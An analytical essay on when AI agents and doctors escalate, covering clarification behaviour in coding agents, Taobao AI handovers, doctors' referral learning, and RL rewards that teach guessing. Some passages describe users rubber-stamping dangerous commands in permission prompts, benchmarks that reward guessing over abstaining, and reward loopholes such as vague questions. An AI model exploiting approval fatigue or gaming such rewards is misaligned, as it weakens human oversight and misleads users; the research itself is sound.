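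Claude Code was held back more by a loophole in the original guidance, which let an agent skip a question if it believed the existing code contained the answer. Claude Code often believed this. When the researchers closed the loophole, its pass rate rose by about a fifth. The same change did not help Codex, which was already asking about as much as it could. A firm that copied its Codex instructions into Claude Code would therefore get much less benefit from them.

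This comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from the harness, because Codex ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.7. But the researchers also ran GPT-5.5 in a research harness called SWE-agent, where it tended to ask early, whereas in Codex it explored the code first. Since the model was the same, the harness must have changed when it asked.

The gains also overstate how useful such instructions would be in ordinary work, because every HiL-Bench task has gaps to ask about.

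### How users change the price

Anthropic published data in February 2026 on how people use Claude Code. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks became more complex.

An agent with a constant threshold would also behave this way, since it is more likely to be wrong on a hard task. The result is encouraging, but it does not show that the agent asks often enough or at the right moments. Anthropic warns that some questions may be unnecessary and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before acting, may affect the figures.

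Most of the agent's stops were requests for information. Users also interrupted the agent, and in 32% of those interruptions they supplied missing technical context or corrected it. Some of these users were probably answering a question the agent should have asked.

Requests for approval are a separate matter, because the harness makes them. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used Claude Code around ten times. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

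Experience may not have caused the whole change. People who use a coding agent 750 times are unusual, and many of them may have preferred to give it more freedom from the start. But someone who uses the agent all day has a clear incentive to give it more freedom, because each time it asks, it breaks their concentration, and they can stop the interruptions by changing one setting.

### The cost to the people who answer

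When a delegate escalates, someone else has to do the work. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, measured this at Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly chose 302 of 647 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent. The agent answered customers with standard problems while the workers handled other chats themselves. The other 345 workers handled all their chats without the agent.

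The agent handled 11,069 chats, and 65% of them went on to a member of staff. In 44% of the chats, monitoring software passed on a problem that the agent couldn't handle. In 9% the software detected that the customer was frustrated or doubtful, and in 12% a staff member stepped in without waiting for the software. The researchers compared each group with similar chats that staff had handled from the start.

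| How the chat reached staff | Change in length | Change in customer rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Software found a technical problem | +19.1% | No significant change |
| Software found an unhappy customer | +40.8% | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | +9.5% | −0.52 |
| Never (the agent finished alone) | −64.6% | −0.86 |

(Wang and colleagues calculated the changes in length from logarithms, which makes large changes inexact. Converted to ordinary percentages, the increase for unhappy customers is about 50% and the saving when the agent finished alone is about 48%.)

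A handover therefore took more of the customer's time, and it saved the staff less work than one might hope. After taking over a technical problem, a worker typically exchanged 5.5 rounds of messages with the customer, compared with an average of 7.2 rounds for all chats across the experiment, most of which were about less standard problems.

Staff put less effort into the chats with unhappy customers. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical handover, and did less to look for information and offer solutions. These customers were also more likely to contact Taobao again about the same problem within a week. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw these chats as hard to rescue and gave up on them. The software usually flagged these chats late, after the customer had become annoyed.

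Pay may have made this worse. Alibaba paid workers by the number of chats for the kind of chat the agent could handle, and added a bonus for quality only on other chats. A worker who took over from the agent therefore had little financial reason to spend time on an angry customer. The people who answer questions have private costs too, and an escalation is worth less if they don't share the principal's interest in a good answer.

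The fall of 0.93 points probably overstates the damage done by late handovers. The researchers matched chats by features such as problem type and customer history, but they selected the late-handover group because its customers had become unhappy, while the comparison group included many who never became unhappy. Ratings also fell by 0.86 points when the agent finished alone, although those customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Many of them may simply have disliked dealing with an AI.

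Other customers benefited. In chats that the agent could not handle, workers with its help switched away less often, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. Across all chats, average length fell by 3.2%, with no significant change in ratings. But the agent handled only a small share of the chats. If it had passed hundreds more to each worker, the workers' spare attention might have disappeared.

### Too many questions make the answers worse

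Asking too often wastes the time of the person asked and can also lower q, the chance that the answer is right. A specialist with a full clinic has less time for each patient, and a user who has approved fifty harmless commands may stop reading new ones.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives evidence of the second problem. Users approved 97% of the agent's requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of its plans. Users may read plans more carefully, but plans may also need changing more often, since most individual commands are harmless.

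In one experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with a coding agent, and in each session replaced one request for permission with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

Suppose that one command in 100 is dangerous, and that letting it through does 1,000 units of harm, while having to answer a request does one. Asking about all 100 commands then does 100 units of harm. If the user blocks 17% of the dangerous commands, asking prevents 170 units on average, so it is worthwhile. If the user blocks only 5%, asking prevents 50 units, and the requests do more harm than good. The user would be better off if the harness asked only about the riskiest commands, because there would be fewer requests and each would be more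 likely to matter. Banks that report every transfer create the same problem for investigators.

The testers were not protecting their own code, so they may have been less careful than real users. Fatigue may also explain only part of the decline, because people who click through requests without reading them reach the fiftieth request sooner and may have made up more of the group that saw the dangerous command late. Anthropic was using the results to support a product that replaces most of these requests with an automatic check. But even early in a session, the testers approved about five dangerous commands out of six, so when a harness asks for permission, the user's approval doesn't guarantee that they considered the request.

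## Feedback from past decisions

What happened to earlier patients also affects how readily a doctor refers, but doctors learn only some of those outcomes. If the family doctor sends the man with chest pain to hospital, a letter will usually come back with a diagnosis. If the doctor sends him home and hears nothing, the man may have recovered or may have had a heart attack that another doctor treated.

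Doctors can notice unnecessary referrals much more easily than missed illness. Suppose a doctor refers 100 borderline patients and keeps another 100 at home, and one patient in each group is seriously ill. The doctor will learn from specialists' letters that 99 referrals found nothing, but may never hear about the ill patient at home. From this record, the doctor would probably decide to refer less, even if missing the illness is 200 times as bad as making a referral.

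Even a complete record would show only what happened after the doctor's choice. Winkler and colleagues interviewed a doctor who had referred an 82-year-old woman with chest pain and breathlessness on the stairs. The hospital found a diseased heart valve and widespread coronary disease. She had bypass surgery, developed heart failure and a severe infection, and died six months later. The doctor was sure she would still be alive if she had never seen a cardiologist, and now prefers to wait and see. But she was already very ill, and nobody can know how long she would have lived without the operation.

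### When serious illness is rare

Suppose a doctor keeps 100 borderline patients at home each year, and each has a 1% chance of serious disease. The chance that none of them has it is 0.99^100, or 37%. The chance is also 37% for exactly one case, and 26% for two or more.

A doctor can go a year without a miss by chance, and may then conclude that the threshold is safe. If each patient's risk were 3%, the level at which NICE generally recommends urgent referral for suspected cancer, about one doctor in 20 would have no misses in a year. If doctors hear about only half of the illnesses they miss, 22% would hear of no misses in a year at a 3% risk, and 61% at a 1% risk.

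One miss can then push the doctor too far the other way. Suppose the doctor thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2%. With either risk, about three years in ten would have exactly one miss, so a year with one miss should only lower the doctor's probability that the risk is 2% from 50% to 47%.

The miss may also have resulted from a good policy. If a referral does 1 unit of harm and missing the disease does 50, then not referring 100 patients who each have a 1% risk does 50 units of harm on average, while referring them all does 100. A doctor who reacts to one miss by referring all such patients would double the expected harm.

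### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the *hot stove effect* after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. People repeat what has worked and avoid what has gone badly. They therefore keep choosing an option that seems better than it is, and discover their mistake, but they stop choosing one that seems worse than it is, and never find out.

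Suppose that many doctors each keep 100 patients a year at home, that each patient has a 1% risk of a miss, and that keeping them at home is the right decision. Each doctor continues until a year with two or more misses, and refers all such patients after that. About 26% of the doctors will switch in the first year and 78% within five years, even though the patients are no different and no doctor was averse to risk at the start.

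Denrell and March offer their argument as an alternative to explanations based on traits such as risk aversion. This matters for the research on temperament, because a doctor who looks risk-averse may be cautious because of bad luck years earlier. Learning more slowly or remembering less reliably reduces the bias, but it also makes people stay longer with options that really are bad.

Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the argument to people who choose an option less often when they think it is worse, but don't abandon it completely. They collect less evidence about it, so they correct an unfairly low opinion more slowly than an unfairly high one.

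Referral differs from the stove in that the doctor usually learns the result. A doctor who starts sending every patient with back pain and nausea to hospital will receive letters showing that most of them had healthy hearts. These letters could correct the doctor's estimate of the risk, though the doctor may read each one as reassurance rather than as a sign that the referral was unnecessary. The doctor gets no such letters about patients who stay at home, so a habit of referring too few patients may be harder to correct than a habit of referring too many.

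### How doctors react when a patient is harmed

The hot stove effect should be stronger for treatments, since a doctor who stops prescribing a drug doesn't learn how later patients would have done on it. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) studied warfarin prescribing in Ontario. Warfarin lowers the risk of strokes caused by atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but it can cause dangerous bleeding.

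The researchers found 530 doctors who had a patient bleed severely while taking warfarin and who also treated other patients with atrial fibrillation in the 90 days before and after the bleed. For each doctor, they compared the last of these other patients treated before the bleed with the first treated after it. The share who received warfarin fell from 48.5% to 41.9%. Adjusted for the patients' risks, the odds of receiving it were 21% lower after the bleed.

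The reaction faded slowly. The odds of prescribing warfarin were 40% lower three to six months after the bleed, which corresponds to a fall of about 12 percentage points. They were 39% lower at six to nine months and 28% lower at nine to twelve months. More than 90% of the patients were at high risk of stroke, so many of those who went without warfarin probably should have had it.

Choudhry and colleagues also studied 704 doctors with a patient who had a stroke while not taking warfarin. These doctors did not prescribe significantly more warfarin afterwards. However, the study could reliably detect only an increase of about 30% or more in the odds of prescribing it. The estimated odds were 22% and 23% higher in the second half of the year, so the doctors may have reacted slightly, but any reaction was later and weaker than that of the doctors whose patients bled.

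Other events could have changed the doctors' prescribing at the same time, but a general change in their patients or habits is less likely because their use of ACE inhibitors, another group of heart drugs, stayed about the same after both bleeds and strokes. Some doctors may not have known about the bleed, in which case the effect on those who did was larger.

Choudhry and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference: a dramatic bleed is easy to remember, and doctors may regret harm from a treatment they gave more than harm from one they withheld. The change lasted, which fits the hot stove effect, but lasting fear would produce the same pattern in these data. A better test would be to show some of the doctors how their colleagues' patients had done on warfarin. If prescribing stayed low because doctors lacked evidence, it should recover sooner in this group.

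It is less obvious which referral mistake a doctor will regret more. Sending home a patient who then dies may feel like the doctor's own act, while a harmful operation after a referral is partly the work of other people. The doctors whom Winkler and colleagues interviewed said they became more willing to refer after missing or nearly missing heart disease, and less willing after a referral led to harm.

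Other research mostly describes the first reaction. In *I Can't Find Anything Wrong*, an interview study about blood clots in the lung, some family doctors said that one traumatic case influenced their care more than objective evidence did. *Why clinicians overtest*, a review, found that clinicians with recent bad experiences tended to test more aggressively. It also cites suggestions that a good experience ordering a test can encourage more testing. A doctor could therefore test more both after a miss and after a test that found something.

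### Telling doctors how often they refer

Health systems can give doctors feedback they would not otherwise get. In *audit and feedback*, someone measures a professional's work, compares it with a standard or with colleagues' work, and reports the result to the professional. The simplest version for referral is to tell doctors how often they refer patients.

*Interventions to improve outpatient referrals from primary care to secondary care* (Akbari, Mayhew and colleagues, 2008) is a Cochrane systematic review of 17 studies, only one of which tested feedback on referral rates. That study found no significant change in the number of referrals or in how appropriate they were. But it followed doctors for only four months after the feedback, so it is weak evidence that such feedback never works.

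Other methods did better. Guidelines improved referrals in four out of five studies when they came with a form reminding the GP what to check first, but sending out guidelines alone did not work in either of the two studies that tried it. Teaching that involved hospital specialists worked in two out of three studies. In a more recent review, *Interventions to improve referrals from primary care to outpatient specialist services* (2025), Bolton Saghdaoui, Lampridou and colleagues found no single approach that works everywhere, and they favour combining measures in general practice and in hospitals.

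A later trial, reported in *Improving appropriate urgent GP cancer referrals* (Behavioural Insights Team, 2018), did change referral rates. It covered 244 practices in Greater Manchester that made fewer urgent cancer referrals than the English average. Each practice received three letters within a month. The practices with the lowest rates learned that 70% of practices in the area referred more than they did, and the letters stressed that urgent referral was critical for finding cancer early. Practices started at different times, in random order, as in the Australian trial of visiting paediatricians.

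Referrals rose by 9.6%, from 223.5 to 245 per 100,000 patients a month. Most of the increase came from the lowest referrers, whose rate rose by 17%. The effect seemed to last for six months, the longest the team followed any practice.

The team did not measure how many additional cancers the practices found. It expected 90 from 1,281 additional referrals, or one in 14, which is close to the ordinary conversion rate. But additional referrals are likely to be borderline cases. If between one in 20 and one in 31 led to a cancer diagnosis, the rate estimated earlier for the national increase in referrals, the number would be about 40 to 65. That might still be well worth the £1,220 the team spent on the letters, but hospitals also had to see the additional patients.

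Trials of other medical decisions suggest that effects of this size are typical. Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Audit and feedback*, reviewed 292 randomised studies, mostly about prescribing and ordering tests. On average, feedback raised the share of decisions that followed the recommended practice by 6.2 percentage points. The median gain was 2.7 points, and a quarter of the results showed no improvement.

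Feedback worked better when doctors had more room to improve and when it covered their own work instead of their team's. Comparing doctors with the best performers and giving them specific advice on what to change also seemed to help, but comparing them with the average did not. These findings are hard to apply to referral, because nobody knows which doctors in a league table of referral rates are the best, so the table can only compare doctors with the average.

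Letters can also reduce how often doctors prescribe drugs or request scans. Canadian researchers sent one letter to the quarter of doctors who prescribed the most antibiotics, and *Effect of Antibiotic-Prescribing Feedback to High-Volume Primary Care Physicians* reports that prescriptions fell by 5%. In Australia, the Chief Medical Officer wrote to GPs who often requested scans of joints, muscles and bones. *Effect of an individualized audit and feedback intervention* found that GPs who got a letter requested 27.7 scans per 1,000 consultations over the next year, compared with 30.4 among those who didn't.

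The Australian effect seems to have faded. According to The Medical Republic's *Nudge letters curb unnecessary imaging*, the reduction was 10.6% over six months, 9.2% over 12 and 8.0% over 18. If GPs requested about the same number of scans in each half-year, the reduction was about 8% in the second half-year and 6% in the third.

A change in the rate is not necessarily an improvement. Emergency doctors in *Reduced Computed Tomography Use in the Emergency Department Evaluation of Headache* ordered 9.6% fewer head scans after reviewing their own data, whereas a year of teaching had not reduced their orders. Deaths and missed diagnoses did not rise significantly, but the researchers found only nine deaths and ten missed diagnoses in the whole study, so they could easily have overlooked a real increase. The study also had no control group.

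A doctor can't learn from a referral rate which decisions to change. If Dr Ames and Dr Bell both received a letter saying that they referred less than their colleagues, and both responded by referring more patients, Ames would mostly add healthy ones, while Bell would add some who were ill. The Manchester letters had a reasonable basis because earlier research had linked low rates of urgent referral to higher cancer mortality, but some low-referring practices may have been unusually good at recognising cancer.

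### Telling doctors what happened to their patients

Outcomes are closer to what a doctor needs to know, but doctors would never hear of some outcomes unless someone told them. In San Diego County, California, the medical examiner wrote to clinicians who had prescribed an opioid painkiller to a patient in the year before the patient died of an overdose. Jason Doctor, who led the trial of these letters, said in the University of Michigan's *Sending letters about their patients' overdoses changes doctors' prescribing habits* that doctors normally see only the patients who survive and return.

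In *Effect of Prescriber Notifications of Patient's Fatal Overdose on Opioid Prescribing*, Jason Doctor, Emily Stewart and colleagues (2023) followed 809 clinicians for a year. In the first three months, the amount of opioids prescribed fell by 9.7% more among clinicians who got a letter about a patient's fatal overdose than among those who did not. In months four to twelve, the difference was 7.1% (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 13.8%). Clinicians who got the letter also started fewer new patients on opioids. But prescribing fell by more than half in both groups over the year, so the letters account for only a small part of the decline.

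The trial doesn't show that news of the death caused the change. The letters came from an official and included advice on safer prescribing, and Jason Doctor and colleagues think that knowing someone was watching may have contributed. The effect was about as large as in the trials that told doctors only their rates. The trials covered different decisions and doctors, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives no sign that feedback about outcomes changes doctors' decisions much more than feedback about rates.

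A letter about one death, like any single miss, is also weak evidence of whether the doctor's usual threshold is wrong. And these letters reported only one kind of error, since no official wrote to the clinicians about patients who had suffered because a doctor refused them painkillers.

Feedback about borderline referrals would have to cover both the patients who were referred and those who weren't. One trial that Akbari and colleagues describe came closer to this than most. GPs who were thinking of referring a patient first asked another doctor in the same practice to see them. The second doctor thought 63% of 173 patients needed an immediate referral. Of the other 64, 13 went to the originally intended specialty within a year, 17 to a different one, and 34 were not referred at all. The first doctors could see what happened when patients they would have referred stayed in the practice.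 These figures count later referrals, not missed illnesses, so they can't show whether it was safe to wait.

### Why experienced doctors seem to refer less

Most of the doctors Winkler and colleagues interviewed believed that experienced doctors watch and wait more often than novices, and rely more on a patient's history and physical signs than on tests. Seven of the nine interviewed had run their practices for at least 15 years, so this is largely experienced doctors' view of themselves.

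If they are right, the hot stove effect can't be the main influence on referral. If it were, doctors with long careers would be more cautious than their younger colleagues, because they have had more time to miss something serious. Letters from specialists may correct most of the overreaction, or doctors may gradually forget their misses.

In the lung cancer test by Kostopoulou and colleagues, GPs with at least 18 years in general practice were no better at choosing whom to refer than less experienced GPs. This result does not support the possible explanation that experienced doctors have learned to recognise who is ill, which would let them refer fewer healthy patients without missing more disease. But the test used invented patients, so it could not measure one advantage of a long career. A GP who has known someone for 20 years can often tell when that person looks unusually ill.

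The difference could also come from selection. Doctors who find it hard to send people home may leave general practice early, or stop working nights and weekends. Those who remain would refer less even if none of them had changed. Older doctors trained when fewer tests were available, and may have kept the habits they learned then. Lack of practice may also contribute, since many of Norway's highest-referring out-of-hours doctors saw few patients.

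Complacency is the most worrying possibility. A doctor who keeps 100 patients a year at home, each with a 1% risk of serious illness, will miss about 20 serious illnesses over 20 years and should hear about several of them. But if only five of those patients each year have a particular combination of symptoms, the doctor will see 100 of them in 20 years, and there is again a 37% chance that none will be seriously ill. If none is, the doctor may feel certain that this combination is harmless.

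Researchers could separate these explanations by following the same doctors for many years. If doctors learn, their referrals should fall without a rise in missed illness. If they become complacent, referrals should fall and missed illness should rise. If selection explains the difference, each doctor's referral rate should stay roughly the same. However, most research compares different doctors at one point in time, according to *Determinants of Medical Practice Variation Among Primary Care Physicians* (Shashar, Codish and colleagues, 2020). Shashar and colleagues planned to track Israeli doctors' use of 16 services from 2003 to 2017, which could show whether individual doctors change with experience. To tell learning from complacency, they would also need to count the illnesses those doctors missed.

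## Training signals that teach an AI agent to ask or to guess

Doctors learn from the outcomes they happen to hear about, while an AI model learns mostly in training, where the developer decides what earns a score. The developer can therefore bias the model towards asking or guessing without meaning to.

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) use a common version of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each task five times. The algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average of the five, then makes attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Training therefore makes asking more common only if attempts that include a question tend to score higher than attempts that don't.

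### Finished work, with nobody to ask

Suppose a coding agent trains on tasks where an automatic check gives 1 point if the finished program works and 0 if it doesn't, and nobody is there to answer questions. One task leaves out a detail that the agent has a 25% chance of guessing correctly. In five attempts, the agent guesses four times, once correctly, and stops to ask once. The average score for the five attempts is 0.2. The correct guess scores 0.8 above that average and the three wrong guesses each score 0.2 below it, so the four guesses score a mean of 0.05 above the average, while the attempt where the agent asks scores 0.2 below it.

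If nobody answers the agent's questions during training, a question always scores 0. Over many tasks, the algorithm will therefore make the agent guess more and ask less, even if a guess has only a 1% chance of being correct. The score doesn't include the harm to the user. If an error were four times as bad for the user as a question, the agent should guess only when it is at least 75% sure.

If a user can answer, the same score should favour asking, because an answer improves the finished work and the score doesn't penalise questions. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions about financial tables, some of them ambiguous. One, about a company's "operating loss carryforward", didn't specify which of two years was meant. Another AI model, given the intended meaning, played the user. After training that rewarded only accurate final answers, Qwen2.5-7B asked for clarification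 on 8.7% of the ambiguous questions and 3.5% of the clear ones.

This is probably because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that a model already produces. Before reinforcement learning, the model had been trained on example conversations that included clarifying questions, but it never asked one when tested. If all five attempts are guesses, the algorithm has no question to reward. An agent that learned to guess when nobody could answer may therefore keep guessing once someone can.

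### Scoring that punishes "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models reward guessing. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer, an "I don't know" or a request for clarification earns 0. A model with a chance p of being right therefore earns p points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right one time in 365, scores higher on average than "I don't know".

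Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and have a 20% chance of guessing right on each of the others. The model that answers "I don't know" to the other 30 scores 70. The model that always guesses scores 76 on average and ranks higher, although it gives about 24 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. The average score from guessing is then

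p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). With that penalty, the guessing model's score falls from 76 to 4, and the honest model keeps its 70.

This is the escalation threshold in another form. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 3. Compared with a correct answer, an error is therefore four times as bad as abstaining.

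Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which a coding agent's repair must pass a set of software tests. A benchmark can change a model's behaviour only if developers train or select models to do well on it. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers do this, but they did not measure how this affects the models' behaviour.

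*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) provides more direct evidence, from maths problems that were unsolvable because information was missing or ambiguous. Standard reinforcement learning could cut models' refusal rate on these problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable reversed much of this drop, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. A maths problem with missing information is much like a specification that omits a necessary detail, although declining to answer is not the same as asking for the detail.

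The models that Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested almost never declined a question, however large the penalty they were told about. A developer would probably have to apply the penalty during training as well as state it in the instructions.

### Raters who see one reply at a time

Suppose a rater in preference training compares two replies to a user's question about football. One gives a full answer about American football, and the other asks which sport the user means. The full answer looks more complete, and the rater can't know how useful the user's response to the clarifying question would have been.

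In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this leads raters to prefer answers that presume what the user meant, so models rarely ask. The explanation is reasonable, but they did not test whether raters have this preference.

The researchers tested a remedy that rates a reply by the final answers it leads to. They took search queries for which different people had given different right answers, and created a simulated user for each answer. When the model asked a clarifying question, each simulated user replied according to the answer they wanted, and a model then gave that user a final answer. The best question was the one that led to correct final answers for the most users. If a direct answer scored as well as a question, the direct answer was preferred, to discourage needless questions.

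The researchers compared this method with an existing reward model, a program that predicts people's ratings, which was trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. With all three base models, the new method's answers scored higher on F1, which balances precision and recall: 32.8 against 28.3 for Llama 2, 36.5 against 30.9 for Llama 3, and 33.9 against 29.5 for Gemma.

All the models in this comparison always asked, so it is evidence that the method teaches better questions, but not that it teaches better judgement about when to ask. When a version of Llama 2 could choose between asking and answering, it answered 44% of the queries directly. In 53.7% of cases, its choice matched people's judgement of whether the query was ambiguous, while random choices at the same rate would have matched in 52.1%. It was better at recognising when a direct answer would be enough (61.9% against 55.4%),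 which matters more to a user than whether the query is technically ambiguous.

Asking also helped on queries with only one right answer, which is suspicious. Llama 2 scored 25.4 on these when it answered directly and 38.3 when it asked first. Zhang and colleagues removed simulated replies that contained the answer, but a simulated user who knows the answer can still give hints that a real user, who is asking because they don't know it, could not.

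### Penalties for harm and free questions

Suppose a developer reacts to a damaging incident by deducting 100 points whenever an agent deletes the wrong files, but nothing for needless questions. The agent should act without asking only if its confidence reaches 1 − c/w, where c is the deduction for a question and w is the deduction for a wrong deletion. Because c is zero, this threshold is 100%, so the agent should ask unless it is completely certain, and reducing w would not change that. Deducting 1 point per question would lower the threshold to 99%, and the developer could then lower it further by reducing w.

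This is a prediction from the rule, and the closest measurement concerns searches instead of questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to problems in reinforcement learning, describes an agent trained without any reward for efficiency. It made far more searches than it needed, many of them nearly identical, and its answers became no more accurate. The agent faced no penalties for harm, and it was querying a search engine instead of asking a person. But the result suggests that an agent may keep requesting information that doesn't help if its training doesn't discourage the requests.

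Some researchers deliberately penalize models for not asking. *When and What to Ask* (2026) trains models on requests from which information has been removed, with a separate list of what the model needs to find out. Before the last turn of a conversation, a model loses 2 points for answering, loses 0.8 for a question that misses everything on the list, and gains 0.8 to 1 for a question that covers at least one item. Even a useless question therefore scores better than an early answer. On the last turn, a model loses 2 points if it is still asking but only 1 for a wrong answer, so it should guess. These scores make sense when every request has something missing. If a developer used them on complete requests, the model would learn to question users who had already said everything necessary.

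### Users who never tire

The simulated users in these experiments also make asking look better than it is. HiL-Bench's simulated human answers immediately, however often the agent asks, and the one Li and colleagues used always has the correct interpretation of the request.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers were more uniformly polite and less accusatory than real ones, and gave more specific information. One simulator included nearly twice as many details, such as ID numbers, in each turn as real people did. The researchers call this an "easy mode" for agents.

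Such users distort both terms of q − c/w, the threshold for asking when answers are unreliable. If the simulated user is always right and asking carries no penalty, the threshold is 100%. In the earlier example of a person who is right nine times in ten, it is 65%. An agent that learned the 100% threshold would ask that person unnecessarily whenever its own chance of being right was between 65% and 100%. The difference between real and simulated users has been measured, but this effect on how often agents ask is still a prediction.

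Agents may not ask less on their own when answers get worse. *Knowing When to Ask*, an essay about research on agents that classify goods for customs, describes an experiment in which researchers lowered the quality of the answers. Accuracy fell by 18.8 percentage points, but the agents asked in nearly the same places as before. The essay presents this as a strength, because bad answers did not disrupt the agents' choice of where to ask. Under the threshold rule, however, an agent that can tell the answers are poor should ask less. These agents followed a prompt and were not specially trained in asking, so training might produce a different result.

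### Paying for useful questions

A developer can instead reward useful questions and penalise needless ones. Li and colleagues added two rewards to the score for accurate final answers. The first is +0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous request, −0.3 when it fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one, and zero when it answers a clear request directly.

If a request has probability a of being ambiguous, asking earns 0.3a − 0.3(1 − a) on average and answering earns −0.3a. Asking is better when a is above one third, so the reward favours asking even for some requests that are probably clear.

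The second reward measures how much the user's reply to the model's question raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the right answer. In the example about the operating loss, an untrained model asked for "more context", and the user just repeated the request. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and found the right figure.

The table shows how often the model asked after training with each combination of rewards. As with the GPs in the lung cancer test, d′ measures discrimination and c measures reluctance to ask. Both are calculated from the other columns.

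| Rewards | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Plus reward for what it asked | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Plus reward for when it asked | 76.3% | 16.7% | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Plus both rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% | 1.8 | −0.2 |

The reward for when to ask made the model much more willing to ask and much better at telling ambiguous requests from clear ones. The reward for what to ask did more to make its questions useful. With both rewards, the F1 score for final answers rose from 68.3 to 79.5.

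The model also asked many needless questions. About 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous, so in 100 requests the fully trained model would ask questions on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. This is unsurprising, because the training rewards asking even when the chance of ambiguity is only one in three. A developer who wanted fewer interruptions could increase the penalty for asking about clear requests. Li and colleagues ran each version of the training only once, so small differences between the rows may be due to chance.

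Rewards for information can also have loopholes. *InfoPO* (2026) rewards an agent when a user's reply changes what the agent is likely to do next. An agent could exploit this by asking vague questions such as "Could you tell me more?", because long replies might change its plans without supplying the missing detail. To check for this, the paper compares vague questions with specific ones that drew replies of similar length.

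### HiL-Bench's training experiment

Elfeki and colleagues tested whether training could improve an agent's judgement on HiL-Bench, where every task has three to five planted gaps. They trained one copy of an open model, Qwen3 32B, on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind.

The model earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. If a question has a chance r of being relevant, it earns on average

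0.3r − 0.1(1 − r) = 0.4r − 0.1,

which is above zero when r is more than 25%. These rewards match the running example, in which a question costs 1 and an error costs 4. There, a question that prevents an error saves 3 overall, and a needless one loses 1. The rewards are a tenth of those amounts, and dividing both by ten leaves the threshold unchanged.

At the end of the task, the model also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, each new gap found adds 0.25, so a relevant question earns 0.55 in total. Asking then raises the expected reward when the chance that the question is relevant is above about 15%. This threshold would be right if an error were about 6.5 times as bad as a question.

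Elfeki and colleagues also set the final reward to zero unless the agent found at least one gap, to prevent it from learning never to ask. This rule has no effect, because an agent that finds no gaps already scores zero on the share of gaps found. The agent still has a reason to ask, because it gets no reward if it never asks, while a reasonably promising question brings some reward on average.

The reward did not depend on whether the finished work was correct. Even so, the trained models passed more of the new tasks, asked a larger share of relevant questions and found more of the gaps. Training on database tasks also improved results on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. The researchers show the size of the gains only in a chart. With 30 test tasks of each kind, each task changes the pass rate by 3.3 percentage points, so a small gain could come from one or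 two tasks.

Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of recognising uncertainty they could not resolve. The increase in relevant questions supports this, since if a model had just asked more, a smaller share of its questions would probably have been relevant. But HiL-Bench's simulated human rejects broad questions and answers narrow ones, so the models may partly have learned to phrase questions narrowly, which would help on both kinds of task.

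The researchers could test whether the models also learned not to ask questions when instructions are complete by giving them the same tasks with nothing missing and counting their questions. Li and colleagues ran a similar check using general-knowledge questions that their model had not trained on, and the model asked for clarification on only 5.6% of one set and 9.4% of another.

The higher HiL-Bench scores of newer models don't reveal which training signals produced the improvement.

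### Rewarding questions at the right time

HiL-Bench gives a relevant question the same reward whether the agent asks it before starting work or just before finishing. An early answer can be much more valuable to the user.

Gulati and colleagues recorded when three models asked questions without prompting, in 100 sessions each on simulated office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In the same researchers' experiment with short tasks, supplying a missing goal had lost most of its value by 30% of the way through. The three models are about a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

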